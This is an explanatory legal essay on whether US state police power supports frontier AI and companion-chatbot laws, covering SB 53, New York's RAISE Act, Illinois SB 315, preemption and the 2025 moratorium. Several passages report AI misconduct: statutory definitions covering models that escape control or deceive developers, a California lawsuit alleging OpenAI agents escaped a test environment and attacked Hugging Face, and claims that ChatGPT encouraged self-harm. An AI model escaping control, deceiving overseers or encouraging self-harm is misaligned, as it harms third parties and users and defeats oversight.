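# State police power as the basis for US state frontier AI laws

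## What is the police power, and does it reach frontier AI?

The police power is a US state's general authority to make laws for the health, safety and welfare of its people. States rely on it when they quarantine the sick, license doctors, zone land or inspect restaurants. Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have also relied on it to impose safety and reporting duties on frontier developers, the companies that train AI models using more computing power than a threshold set in the statute. States also use it to regulate companion chatbots, programs that people talk to as they would to a friend.

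Congress has passed no comparable law. In 2025 some members tried to bar or penalise state AI regulation for up to ten years, but the Senate removed the proposal by 99 votes to 1 on July 1. On December 11, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directs federal agencies to challenge and discourage state AI laws. Much of the dispute concerns the old question of what a state may do on its own authority and what can stop it.

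### Why a state needs no grant of power

Every federal statute must rest on a power listed in the US Constitution, such as the power to regulate commerce among the states, coin money or declare war. James Madison, defending the draft Constitution in *Federalist No. 45*, called these powers "few and defined". State constitutions instead confer a general legislative power, which bills of rights then restrict, as an essay from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, explains. A state legislature can therefore ban a dangerous toy without finding a clause that permits the ban, as long as no rule forbids it.

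Under the Tenth Amendment (1791), powers that the Constitution neither gives to the federal government nor denies to the states stay with the states or the people. In *Gibbons v. Ogden* (1824), Chief Justice John Marshall described what the states had kept as an "immense mass of legislation" that they had never surrendered, including quarantine laws and "health laws of every description." The U.S. Supreme Court nevertheless held that New York could not enforce a steamboat monopoly against Thomas Gibbons, who ran boats between New Jersey and New York City under a federal licence, because the monopoly conflicted with an act of Congress. Marshall coined the phrase "police power" in *Brown v. Maryland* (1827), according to Legarre's *The Historical Background of the Police Power*.

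The Court still describes the two governments in these terms. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), a Pennsylvania microbiologist spread toxic chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of her husband's lover, and the Court held that the federal chemical weapons statute did not cover such a local assault. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that states have "broad authority to enact legislation for the public good" and that the federal government has no such general authority. State officials like to quote that sentence, but the decision supports them less than it seems to. The Court read the statute narrowly because Congress had not clearly indicated that it meant to reach local crime, and it did not decide whether Congress could have covered Bond's conduct with clearer wording.

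### How closely courts look at a safety law

A general power to protect health would mean little if judges second-guessed every use of it. For a while they did.

Courts were lenient at first. In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the Supreme Court upheld a five-dollar fine on Jacobson for refusing a vaccination that the city of Cambridge had ordered during a smallpox outbreak. Jacobson had offered to prove that vaccination did little good and sometimes caused disease. The trial court refused to hear the evidence, and the Supreme Court approved because the choice between rival medical theories belonged to the legislature. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote that judges could strike down a health law only if it had "no real or substantial relation" to health or safety, or if it plainly invaded a constitutional right.

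Later the same year, in *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Court overturned a bakery owner's conviction under a law that limited bakers to ten hours of work a day and sixty a week. It held that the limit violated employers' and employees' freedom to make contracts. New York defended the limit as a health measure, but the majority required a "more direct relation" between the rule and anyone's health, and called the link between a baker's hours and the quality of the bread "too shadowy and thin". Under that standard, a state had to convince judges that its law would do some good.

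The Court abandoned the standard in *West Coast Hotel Co. v. Parrish* (1937), when it upheld Washington State's minimum wage for women. The decision expressly overruled only *Adkins v. Children's Hospital*, a 1923 minimum-wage case, but it rejected the idea on which both *Adkins* and *Lochner* depended, that freedom of contract enjoys special protection. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes added that even if a policy's wisdom is debatable "and its effects uncertain, still the legislature is entitled to its judgment."

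The U.S. Supreme Court showed how far this deference goes in *Williamson v. Lee Optical Co.* (1955), when it upheld an Oklahoma law that stopped opticians from fitting or duplicating lenses without a prescription. Justice William O. Douglas conceded that the law might impose a "needless, wasteful" requirement in many cases. He upheld it anyway for reasons the legislature might have had, without asking whether any legislator had actually held them. The legislature might have thought that prescriptions were needed often enough to justify requiring one every time, or it might have wanted more people to see an eye doctor. Under this standard, called rational-basis review, a court upholds a law if a legislator could rationally have thought that it would serve a legitimate purpose, and the challenger nearly always loses. Courts examine a law much more closely if it burdens a fundamental right,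 such as freedom of speech or religion.

Frontier AI laws aim mostly to prevent disasters that have not happened, such as a terrorist using a model to make a biological weapon, and experts disagree about how likely these are. A developer challenging such a law might call eminent computer scientists to testify that the danger is imaginary, much as Jacobson offered to do with evidence about vaccines. If no fundamental right is at stake, a court will leave the disagreement to the legislature.

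An attack on a frontier AI law as mere speculation would very probably lose under rational-basis review, although the older cases do not fit perfectly. Smallpox was spreading in Cambridge when the city acted, and nobody doubted in 1937 that low wages existed; Hughes was writing about the uncertain effects of a remedy, not an uncertain harm. A challenger could also cite Douglas's statement in *Lee Optical* that it was enough "that there is an evil at hand for correction", and argue that an AI catastrophe is not yet at hand. That argument seems weak, because one of the reasons Douglas accepted for the Oklahoma law was the detection of "latent ailments or diseases" in people who had only come in for new frames. He therefore allowed the state to burden everyone to catch a problem that most of them did not have. States also require inspections of dams that have never failed.

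The complaint that state frontier AI laws burden a handful of large companies and leave smaller ones alone would also fail. Hughes wrote in *West Coast Hotel* that a legislature is "free to recognize degrees of harm" and may start where it thinks the need is clearest. The Court also accepted Oklahoma's decision to exempt sellers of ready-to-wear glasses from its rules for opticians.

### The Tenth Amendment does not reserve AI to the states

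Some defenders of state AI laws claim much more than this. According to *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, published by the venture capital firm a16z, people cited the Tenth Amendment during the 2025 fight over the moratorium as proof that states come first in AI regulation, and a few argued that states had a duty to pass sweeping laws if Congress did not. The firm invests in AI companies and has an obvious interest in the answer, but it is right that the amendment does not support these claims. The firm also rejects the opposite view, that states should stay out of AI altogether.

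The leading case is *United States v. Darby* (1941). Federal prosecutors had charged a lumber manufacturer in Statesboro, Georgia, with breaking new national rules on wages and hours, and the Court upheld the rules as a regulation of interstate commerce, according to the New Georgia Encyclopedia's *United States v. Darby*. The manufacturer objected that the Tenth Amendment left such matters to the states. The Court replied that the amendment states "but a truism that all is retained which has not been surrendered," as quoted in Justia's *Federal Police Power*. A subject therefore belongs to the states alone only if no listed federal power covers it.

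The Commerce Clause gives Congress power over frontier AI. It lets Congress regulate commerce among the states, and the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Lopez* (1995) that this includes any activity that "substantially affects" such commerce. Frontier developers raise money across the country, rent data centres in several states and sell their models nationwide. If Congress could set the wages of lumber workers in Statesboro, it can regulate the training of a model for national sale.

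A state keeps its police power over a subject that Congress can also regulate. Marshall recognized in *Gibbons* that nearly identical measures "may flow from distinct powers". Congress could require AI companies to report serious incidents as a regulation of commerce, and California can require the same reports to protect Californians, each under its own authority. Authority over AI is therefore shared, or concurrent. Describing the police power as whatever the federal government cannot do is misleading, because state and federal powers overlap over a very wide area. Where they overlap, the practical question is what happens when they conflict.

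The Tenth Amendment still has some force. Although it has been called a truism, the Court later wrote that it is "not without significance", as Justia's *Scope and Purpose* notes. The Constitution Annotated (2022), an official commentary prepared for Congress, says the Court has been inconsistent on whether the amendment restricts Congress beyond the limits of its listed powers. The amendment's firmest modern use is the anti-commandeering rule, which bars the federal government from ordering states to pass, refrain from passing or administer laws. The National Conference of State Legislatures invoked the amendment against the Justice Department in September 2025, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Algorithmic Supremacy*. But even Hung (2026), who draws on the amendment to criticise the moratorium, recommends cooperation between the two levels of government rather than exclusive state control.

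### Is training a model a local matter?

Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law and Antoine Langrée, a student of law and international affairs, argue in *Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (2026) for a narrower police power, one that may not cover the training of AI models. The Foundation for Economic Education, a free-market think tank, republished the essay from the website Law & Liberty. Their standard for a proper police measure is quarantine, which applies only to people who are in the community or coming into it and directly lowers the risk to residents. They think Illinois's rules on AI in hiring meet that standard. They consider the frontier safety laws in California (SB 53) and New York (the RAISE Act) "particularly open to challenge", because these laws tend to regulate laboratories before deployment in the state and protect residents in a way that is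 "diffuse at best". They expect laws on training itself to raise direct interstate commerce problems.

In the Yale Journal on Regulation, Frazier compares AI with pork. He argues that a farmer can build special pens for pigs bound for California, but a laboratory cannot afford one training run for the Bay Area and another for everybody else, so a change that one state forces on training alters the product for the whole country. In testimony to a House committee, he argued that matters of national economic and political stability belong to the federal government alone, even if Congress has not acted on them.

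The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also finds that the case for federal regulation is strongest for model development, which it calls a national industry, although it adds that the chaos many people feared from conflicting state rules has not materialised. This is advice about who should regulate, and a state can have the legal authority to regulate something even if the federal government would do it better.

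The narrow reading has some support in the old cases. In *Jacobson*, Harlan wrote of a state's laws on matters "completely within its territory" that do not necessarily affect people in other states. But he was listing what the Court had already approved. In the same passage, he noted that the Court had declined to define the limits of the police power, which covered "at least" reasonable rules for public health and safety. Frazier and Langrée's demand for a direct benefit to residents also seems closer to *Lochner* than to *Lee Optical*. They cite *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn*, a 2020 case about pandemic limits on worship, but the Court examined those limits closely because they burdened religious exercise.

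The main reply to them is that a danger shared with other states is still a danger to a state's own residents. A pandemic that began with help from an AI model would kill Californians as well as people elsewhere. Frazier and Langrée mention this argument and answer that the police power has limits. It does, but that does not show that protecting residents against a shared danger falls outside those limits. Governor Gavin Newsom defended a state role even when he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter California safety bill, in 2024. He wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. Kohler (2025), in *Technology Federalism*, quotes the message as evidence that states have become "regulators of first resort" for new technology.

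Frazier's point about the cost of training can also support either side. If a laboratory makes one model for the whole country, Californians' safety depends on that single process, and a rule that covers only deployment in California might come too late, for instance if somebody steals the model before its release. Several leading developers also have their headquarters in California, an advantage that New York and Illinois largely lack. A law that requires managers in San Francisco to write and follow a safety plan clearly governs conduct within California.

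The part of the narrow reading that survives is a complaint on behalf of people outside the state. People in Texas may have to live with a model shaped by legislators they cannot vote out. Federal courts take that kind of complaint seriously, but they hear it under the Commerce Clause, and they do not ordinarily strike down a law just for going beyond the police power. The Commerce Clause cases are unlikely to settle the complaint neatly. A paper from the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, calls them all sound law but expresses doubt that a single doctrine could explain them.

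The better view is that the police power covers frontier AI laws, including duties that bear on training. But valid federal law can still displace a state law that falls within the police power. A court can also strike the law down under the dormant Commerce Clause, which courts apply to state laws that discriminate against or unduly burden interstate commerce, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. Finally, the law can be invalid because it violates an individual right, most likely freedom of speech if the law makes companies publish documents about their own products.

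## What do the state laws require, and how do they rest on this power?

California, New York and Illinois have passed nearly the same law. A large AI developer must publish a plan for preventing catastrophes, follow it, and tell the state about serious incidents. California's first attempt, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), known as SB 1047, would have gone much further. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent disasters and forbidden them to release a model that remained too dangerous.

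### From a duty of care to a published plan

SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million, along with expensive modified versions of them. Before training began, a developer would have had to protect the model against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the training and every copy under its control. The developer would have had to guard against harms including mass casualties from a biological weapon and $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the developer could not have released the model or used it for anything beyond training, testing and legal compliance.

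An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. The attorney general could have sued for damages, court orders and penalties, and the largest penalties would have risen with the cost of the computing used to train the model. If a violation hurt people, damaged property or put the public in imminent danger, the developer of a model trained with $100 million of computing would have faced a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

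Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected to the bill's design. Because the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, he thought it could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, yet applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

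Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which followed a report from a group of experts he had convened after the veto. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025) presented the law as good for both innovation and public safety. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch".

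The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework". The framework explains how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, what it does if it finds them, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The law contains no shutdown requirement, general duty of care, outside audit or ban on releasing a dangerous model, and the company chooses its own danger thresholds. But the attorney general can seek a penalty if the company breaks its own framework, so a promise that used to be voluntary is now binding. One drawback is that a company with a vague framework runs less risk of a penalty than a company with an exacting one.

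SB 53 addresses only some of Newsom's objections. It keeps the 10²⁶ threshold and adds a revenue test, so its heaviest duties still fall on the biggest companies, regardless of the setting in which their models are used. The legislature acknowledged that smaller developers' models might become dangerous, and it told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions every year from 2027. But the main change from SB 1047 was that SB 53 required less of developers. This suggests that how much SB 1047 required mattered at least as much as the reasons in the veto message.

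### Three laws with almost one text

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that the legislature passed the following March. The amending bill, printed in January 2026, repealed the original text and replaced it with language very close to California's (New York State Senate, 2026). The official code lists the act as effective from January 1, 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

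| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing cost | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; heaviest duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Main duties | Reasonable care, shutdown capability, yearly audit | Publish and follow a safety framework | Publish and follow a framework; register with the state | Publish and follow a framework; register; yearly audit |
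| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Highest penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| In force | Never | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |

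All three enacted laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

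Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new model, and none may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and report to the state, normally every three months, on the dangers of models they use internally. The main penalty clauses apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer must report a serious incident but faces no fine under these clauses if it fails to.

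The definition of a reportable incident is narrow. It covers theft or loss of control of the model that causes death or bodily injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. A near miss with no injury and no deception may therefore go unreported.

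The states differ mostly in how they supervise developers. New York creates an office within its Department of Financial Services, makes large developers pay for it, and lets it consider further reporting requirements. No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a statement with this office. The statement covers little more than the company's identity, owners and contacts, so the requirement is closer to registration than to licensing. Illinois has a similar requirement, and both states can charge $1,000 for each day a statement is missing.

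Illinois also brings back the yearly audit from SB 1047. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. New York dropped audits and whistleblower protections while negotiating its law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. California and Illinois protect employees who report dangers.

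New York's act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. MultiState suggests that this limit may help defend the act against legal challenges. In practice it excludes very few models, since a model sold nationwide will almost certainly operate in New York.

States have long used the police power to require doctors to report infectious diseases, so that officials can respond before an outbreak spreads. The frontier AI laws require incident reports for the same reason, but officials can do less with them. California's Office of Emergency Services reviews the reports and may pass them on to other agencies, but SB 53 gives it no power to stop a model. The lack of that power is a fair criticism of the law as policy, but it would not defeat the law under rational-basis review, because a legislator could reasonably think that early warning helps.

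### Why the laws need not name the police power

None of these texts names the police power, but the findings in the two California bills and the New York act describe dangers to the public. SB 1047 warned of "novel threats to public safety and security". In SB 53, the California Legislature expressed concern about "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control", and found that prompt reports would keep authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". The New York State Senate bill repeats the finding about prompt reports almost word for word. It also repeats California's opening finding that the state is "leading the world in artificial intelligence innovation", with New York's name in place of California's.

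Illinois's act has no findings, so readers have to infer its purpose from its provisions and its supporters' statements. The act protects employees who report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety". Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the bill, described it as "putting responsible safeguards in place before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to the Illinois Senate Democrats. Before signing it, Pritzker argued that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, the Daily Herald reported.

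The omission does not weaken any of the laws, since a state legislature does not need a specific grant of authority. Lawyers usually raise the police power only when someone challenges a statute. Congress does need a specific grant, but even so, the Supreme Court held in *Woods v. Cloyd W. Miller Co.* (1948) that the validity of a federal act does not depend on whether Congress named the power behind it.

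Findings can still help a state in court, though they make little difference under rational-basis review. They matter more if a judge has to weigh a law's benefits against its burdens, and Illinois would then have less to cite than California.

### Federal standards and local rules

SB 53 does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law", and SB 1047 had the same clause. This concedes almost nothing, because valid federal law displaces state law whether or not the state agrees. The New York and Illinois acts have no such clause and are no harder to preempt. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a developer's contract with a federal agency. This is a larger concession, because such a contract might not displace state law on its own.

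All three states also let developers satisfy state law by following a federal standard. In California, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead. If it fails to meet that standard, it violates the California law, so the state can enforce federal guidance that would not otherwise be binding. New York has the same arrangement but requires developers to provide copies of their federal reports.

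The Illinois version covers more because compliance with a designated federal standard counts as compliance with the whole act, not just its reporting rules. But it is harder to use because the federal standard must also require independent audits that are substantially equivalent to, or stricter than, the state's own. A federal law limited to transparency would therefore not qualify.

California and Illinois leave their own cities much less room to regulate. California's SB 53 overrides any local rule adopted on or after January 1, 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, cannot pass its own version. Illinois goes further and makes the regulation of frontier models an "exclusive power and function of the State". New York's act has no clause on local rules. California and Illinois thus object to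 a patchwork of city rules much as AI companies object to a patchwork of state rules, but a state legislature has much broader control over its cities than Congress has over the states.

### Companion chatbots are a more traditional subject

Frontier laws guard against disasters that may never happen and whose victims could be anywhere, while a companion-chatbot law protects people in the state, often children, from a product they already use. The evidence of harm from chatbots is also more specific. By September 2025, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had spoken with OpenAI's leaders about a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT had guided a teenager to suicide, and about other reports of harm to children, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). An allegation in a lawsuit is not proof, but legislators can examine a particular death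 and ask what might have prevented it.

California's SB 243, which Newsom signed in October 2025, bars an operator from offering a companion chatbot unless the operator has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is not one. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, and it must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for that user.

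New York's AI companion law took effect in November 2025. It requires operators to detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. They must also remind both adults and children every three hours that the companion is not human.

The laws differ more in their remedies than in their duties. Under SB 243, an injured person can sue for a court order, legal fees and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. Only the attorney general can enforce New York's companion law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The frontier laws also leave their penalties to state officials. That makes sense for them because a missing safety framework seldom injures anyone in particular, whereas a chatbot that encourages a teenager's self-harm has an obvious victim.

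### States can sue without a new AI law

Legislatures have used the police power to pass general laws against deceptive business practices and public nuisances, and attorneys general can apply these laws to AI. On November 16, 2026, Bonta sued OpenAI over a July incident in which its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs and misled the public about its safety practices. The state also alleges that the company told investigators about more than 80 losses of control during testing but publicly disclosed only 27.

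The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisances, but not SB 53. The state requests a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, also under the Unfair Competition Law. SB 53 could still matter indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law forbids any "unlawful" business practice, and a breach of another statute can count as one.

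Bonta has good reasons not to build the case on SB 53. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any resulting profits, but SB 53's enforcement clause for developers provides only for civil penalties. The incident may not have been reportable under SB 53 either. Xinhua quotes no finding of death or injury, and Hugging Face reported that the intruders accessed five customer datasets, which falls far short of $1 billion in damage. SB 53's ban on misleading statements seems a closer match for the allegations. In any case, the act preserves duties under other laws, so the older statutes remain available.

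OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state still has to prove its allegations, but OpenAI acknowledges that its models got out and compromised another company's systems. That makes it harder to dismiss the autonomous cyberattacks in SB 53 as speculation.

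Florida had sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, mostly over harm to ChatGPT's users. It alleges that ChatGPT encourages self-harm and violence, causes behavioural addiction and collects data from children without meaningful parental oversight, Fortune (2026) reported. The complaint from the Florida Attorney General's Office relies on the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and on common law, which judges develop through their decisions. The claims include negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, and the state seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). Florida cannot enforce SB 53, which is a California statute.

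In September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, also asked for limits on OpenAI's model development. If a court imposed such limits under general consumer or nuisance law, they would control AI development more directly than any of the three frontier statutes does.

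## Can Congress or the president override state AI laws?

Congress can override a state AI law by passing a valid statute, but the president cannot do so by executive order. Members of Congress and President Trump have both tried to override state AI laws since 2025, but as of early December 2026 they had not displaced any of the three frontier AI laws.

### How federal law displaces state law

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes valid federal law prevail over state law, an effect called preemption. Express preemption occurs when a federal statute explicitly bars states from regulating something. Field preemption occurs when Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly that courts infer it left states no room, even for rules that match the federal ones. Conflict preemption occurs when nobody could obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do.

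State and federal laws can differ a good deal without conflicting. In *Florida Lime & Avocado Growers v. Paul* (1963), California barred avocados with less than 8% oil, while federal rules judged ripeness by picking date and size. The Supreme Court found no preemption because growers could satisfy both tests. A developer that had to report an incident to the federal government within 15 days and to New York within 72 hours could likewise meet both deadlines by reporting to both within 72 hours.

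Whether a state law obstructs a federal one is harder to predict. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that a car should have had an airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint. If a federal AI law deliberately let developers choose how to check their own safety work, Illinois's audit requirement might fail for the same reason.

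Courts deciding whether a federal statute overrides state law start with a presumption in the state's favor. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), Lora Lohr had sued under Florida law after her pacemaker failed and she needed emergency surgery. The manufacturer argued that a federal statute on medical devices barred her claims, but the Supreme Court let them proceed. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that Congress does not "cavalierly pre-empt" state law, and that courts presume the states' "historic police powers" survive unless Congress clearly meant to displace them. A state can therefore defend a frontier AI law against a preemption challenge as a health and safety measure of the kind the presumption protects.

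The presumption against preemption would help states less against a statute that expressly targeted state AI laws. In *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016), the Court wrote that it applies no such presumption when a statute contains an express preemption clause, and instead relies on the clause's wording. So the presumption is most useful to states if Congress regulates AI and leaves its intentions about state law unclear.

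### When a safety purpose counts against a state

In 1976 California stopped approving new nuclear power plants until the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of their waste permanently. Two utilities sued. In *Pacific Gas and Electric v. State Energy Resources Commission* (1983), the Court held that federal law occupied the "entire field of nuclear safety concerns", apart from limited powers that Congress had given the states. If California had adopted the halt because reactors are dangerous, it would have been invalid.

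California instead argued that, without a way to dispose of the waste, plants might have to shut down and electricity customers would bear unpredictable costs. Congress had left the economics of electricity to the states, so the Court upheld the halt. It declined to look for a hidden motive, partly because a state that disliked nuclear power could refuse to build plants on economic grounds anyway.

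If Congress occupied the field of frontier AI safety, the safety purpose that now supports the state laws could count against them. SB 53's findings about biological attacks and loss of control would help a challenger show that the law fell inside the federal field. Even without findings, Illinois's compulsory audit is hard to explain as anything but a safety measure. A state might instead pass a law about misleading customers or investors. But California succeeded in 1983 because Congress had left it a separate subject to regulate, and a federal AI statute might not leave the states one.

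Lawsuits under general state law might fare better. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Court held that federal control of nuclear safety did not bar a state-law award of punitive damages over plutonium contamination, because Congress had assumed that such suits would continue. Public nuisance claims, like California's against OpenAI, could survive on similar reasoning.

For now this is a warning about future legislation, since Congress has not occupied the field.

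### The 2025 moratorium

The House came closest to overriding state AI laws on May 22, 2025, when it passed a budget bill by 215 votes to 214. Section 43201(c) would have barred states and cities from enforcing laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. It exempted laws that treated AI like comparable technology and laws that made AI easier to deploy. The rest of Section 43201 would have given the Commerce Department $500 million to modernise federal computer systems with AI. The section set no safety standard for developers.

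Republican leaders were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill with a simple majority but excludes provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. A flat ban on state AI laws risked exclusion under that rule, so Senator Ted Cruz turned it into a condition on money from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) programme, which helps states extend internet service. He later said the condition applied only to a new $500 million, while Senator Maria Cantwell argued its wording still endangered states' existing grants.

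On June 29, Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a critic of the ban, agreed to shorten it to five years. They also agreed to exempt laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's names and likenesses, as long as those laws did not unduly burden AI. Child-safety groups and others objected that this condition could nullify the exemptions. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day and moved to remove the whole provision.

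On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposed moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill, with only Thom Tillis voting to keep it. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, who had backed the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise deal collapsed. Supporters tried and failed to add preemption to the annual defence bill that autumn.

### Could Congress ban state laws and put nothing in their place?

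Opponents of the moratorium argued that it violated the Tenth Amendment. Their best precedent is *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018). New Jersey wanted to allow sports betting, but a federal statute forbade states to authorise it. The Supreme Court struck the statute down under the anti-commandeering rule, because Congress could ban sports betting itself but could not order New Jersey's legislature to keep a ban in place.

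Justice Samuel Alito's opinion in *Murphy* distinguished valid preemption from commandeering in a way that favours Congress, even though the moratorium, like the law struck down in that case, was an order to states. A preemption statute must rest on one of Congress's listed powers and be best read as regulating private parties rather than states. Alito gave the example of the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which forbids states to regulate airlines' prices and routes. Although the provision is addressed to states, it gives airlines a federal right to set their own fares.

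A court could read the moratorium the same way, as giving AI companies a federal right to build and sell models free of state rules aimed at AI. The betting statute gave private parties no such right. Congress has also barred states from taxing internet access since 1998 without creating a federal tax to replace theirs. The moratorium would therefore probably be valid even without a federal safety standard.

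This is not certain, because a challenger could argue that the moratorium, unlike the airline statute, regulated nobody except the states. The airline statute was part of a wider federal scheme, and federal officials kept the power to punish unfair practices by airlines. But the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, would still have had authority over AI companies, and Congress may choose deregulation as its policy. The stronger objection to a bare moratorium is that it would be bad policy.

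Congress faces separate limits if it makes the ban a condition of federal money. It must state the condition clearly, relate it to the purpose of the spending, and not apply so much pressure that states have no real choice. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Court allowed Congress to withhold 5% of highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), it found that Congress had gone too far by threatening to take all of a state's Medicaid money, often more than a tenth of its budget, if the state refused to expand the programme.

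The threatened loss of broadband money is much closer to the one in *Dole*. California's whole BEAD allocation was about $1.9 billion, to be spent over several years, while the state's annual budget exceeds $300 billion. The link between the money and the condition is weaker than in *Dole*, because teenage drinking obviously affects road safety, while rural fibre-optic cable has little to do with whether an AI laboratory publishes a plan for preventing biological attacks. But courts have seldom been strict in requiring the condition to relate to the purpose of the funding, so the Senate's version would probably have survived if its terms were clear.

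### Why the executive order preempts nothing by itself

The Supremacy Clause gives the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties priority over state law. An agency's rules can also displace state law if Congress gave the agency the power to make them. A president's preference cannot displace state law. In *Puerto Rico Department of Consumer Affairs v. Isla Petroleum* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to infer a ban on local petrol price rules from Congress's decision to end federal price controls. It wrote that there is no preemption "in vacuo", meaning without a constitutional provision or a statute behind it.

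Executive Order 14365 does not claim that the president can override state AI laws on his own. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), tells officials to carry it out "consistent with applicable law" and directs two presidential advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress. Four days after Trump signed it, Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Butler is right about the law, but the order gives federal agencies several ways to make state laws more expensive to pass and defend.

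#### The AI Litigation Task Force

The attorney general created the task force on January 9, 2026. Its "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the president's policy. The Justice Department's founding memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), lists as grounds that a law interferes with interstate commerce, is preempted by existing federal regulations or is otherwise unlawful. The task force can sue, but a judge has to agree that a law is invalid.

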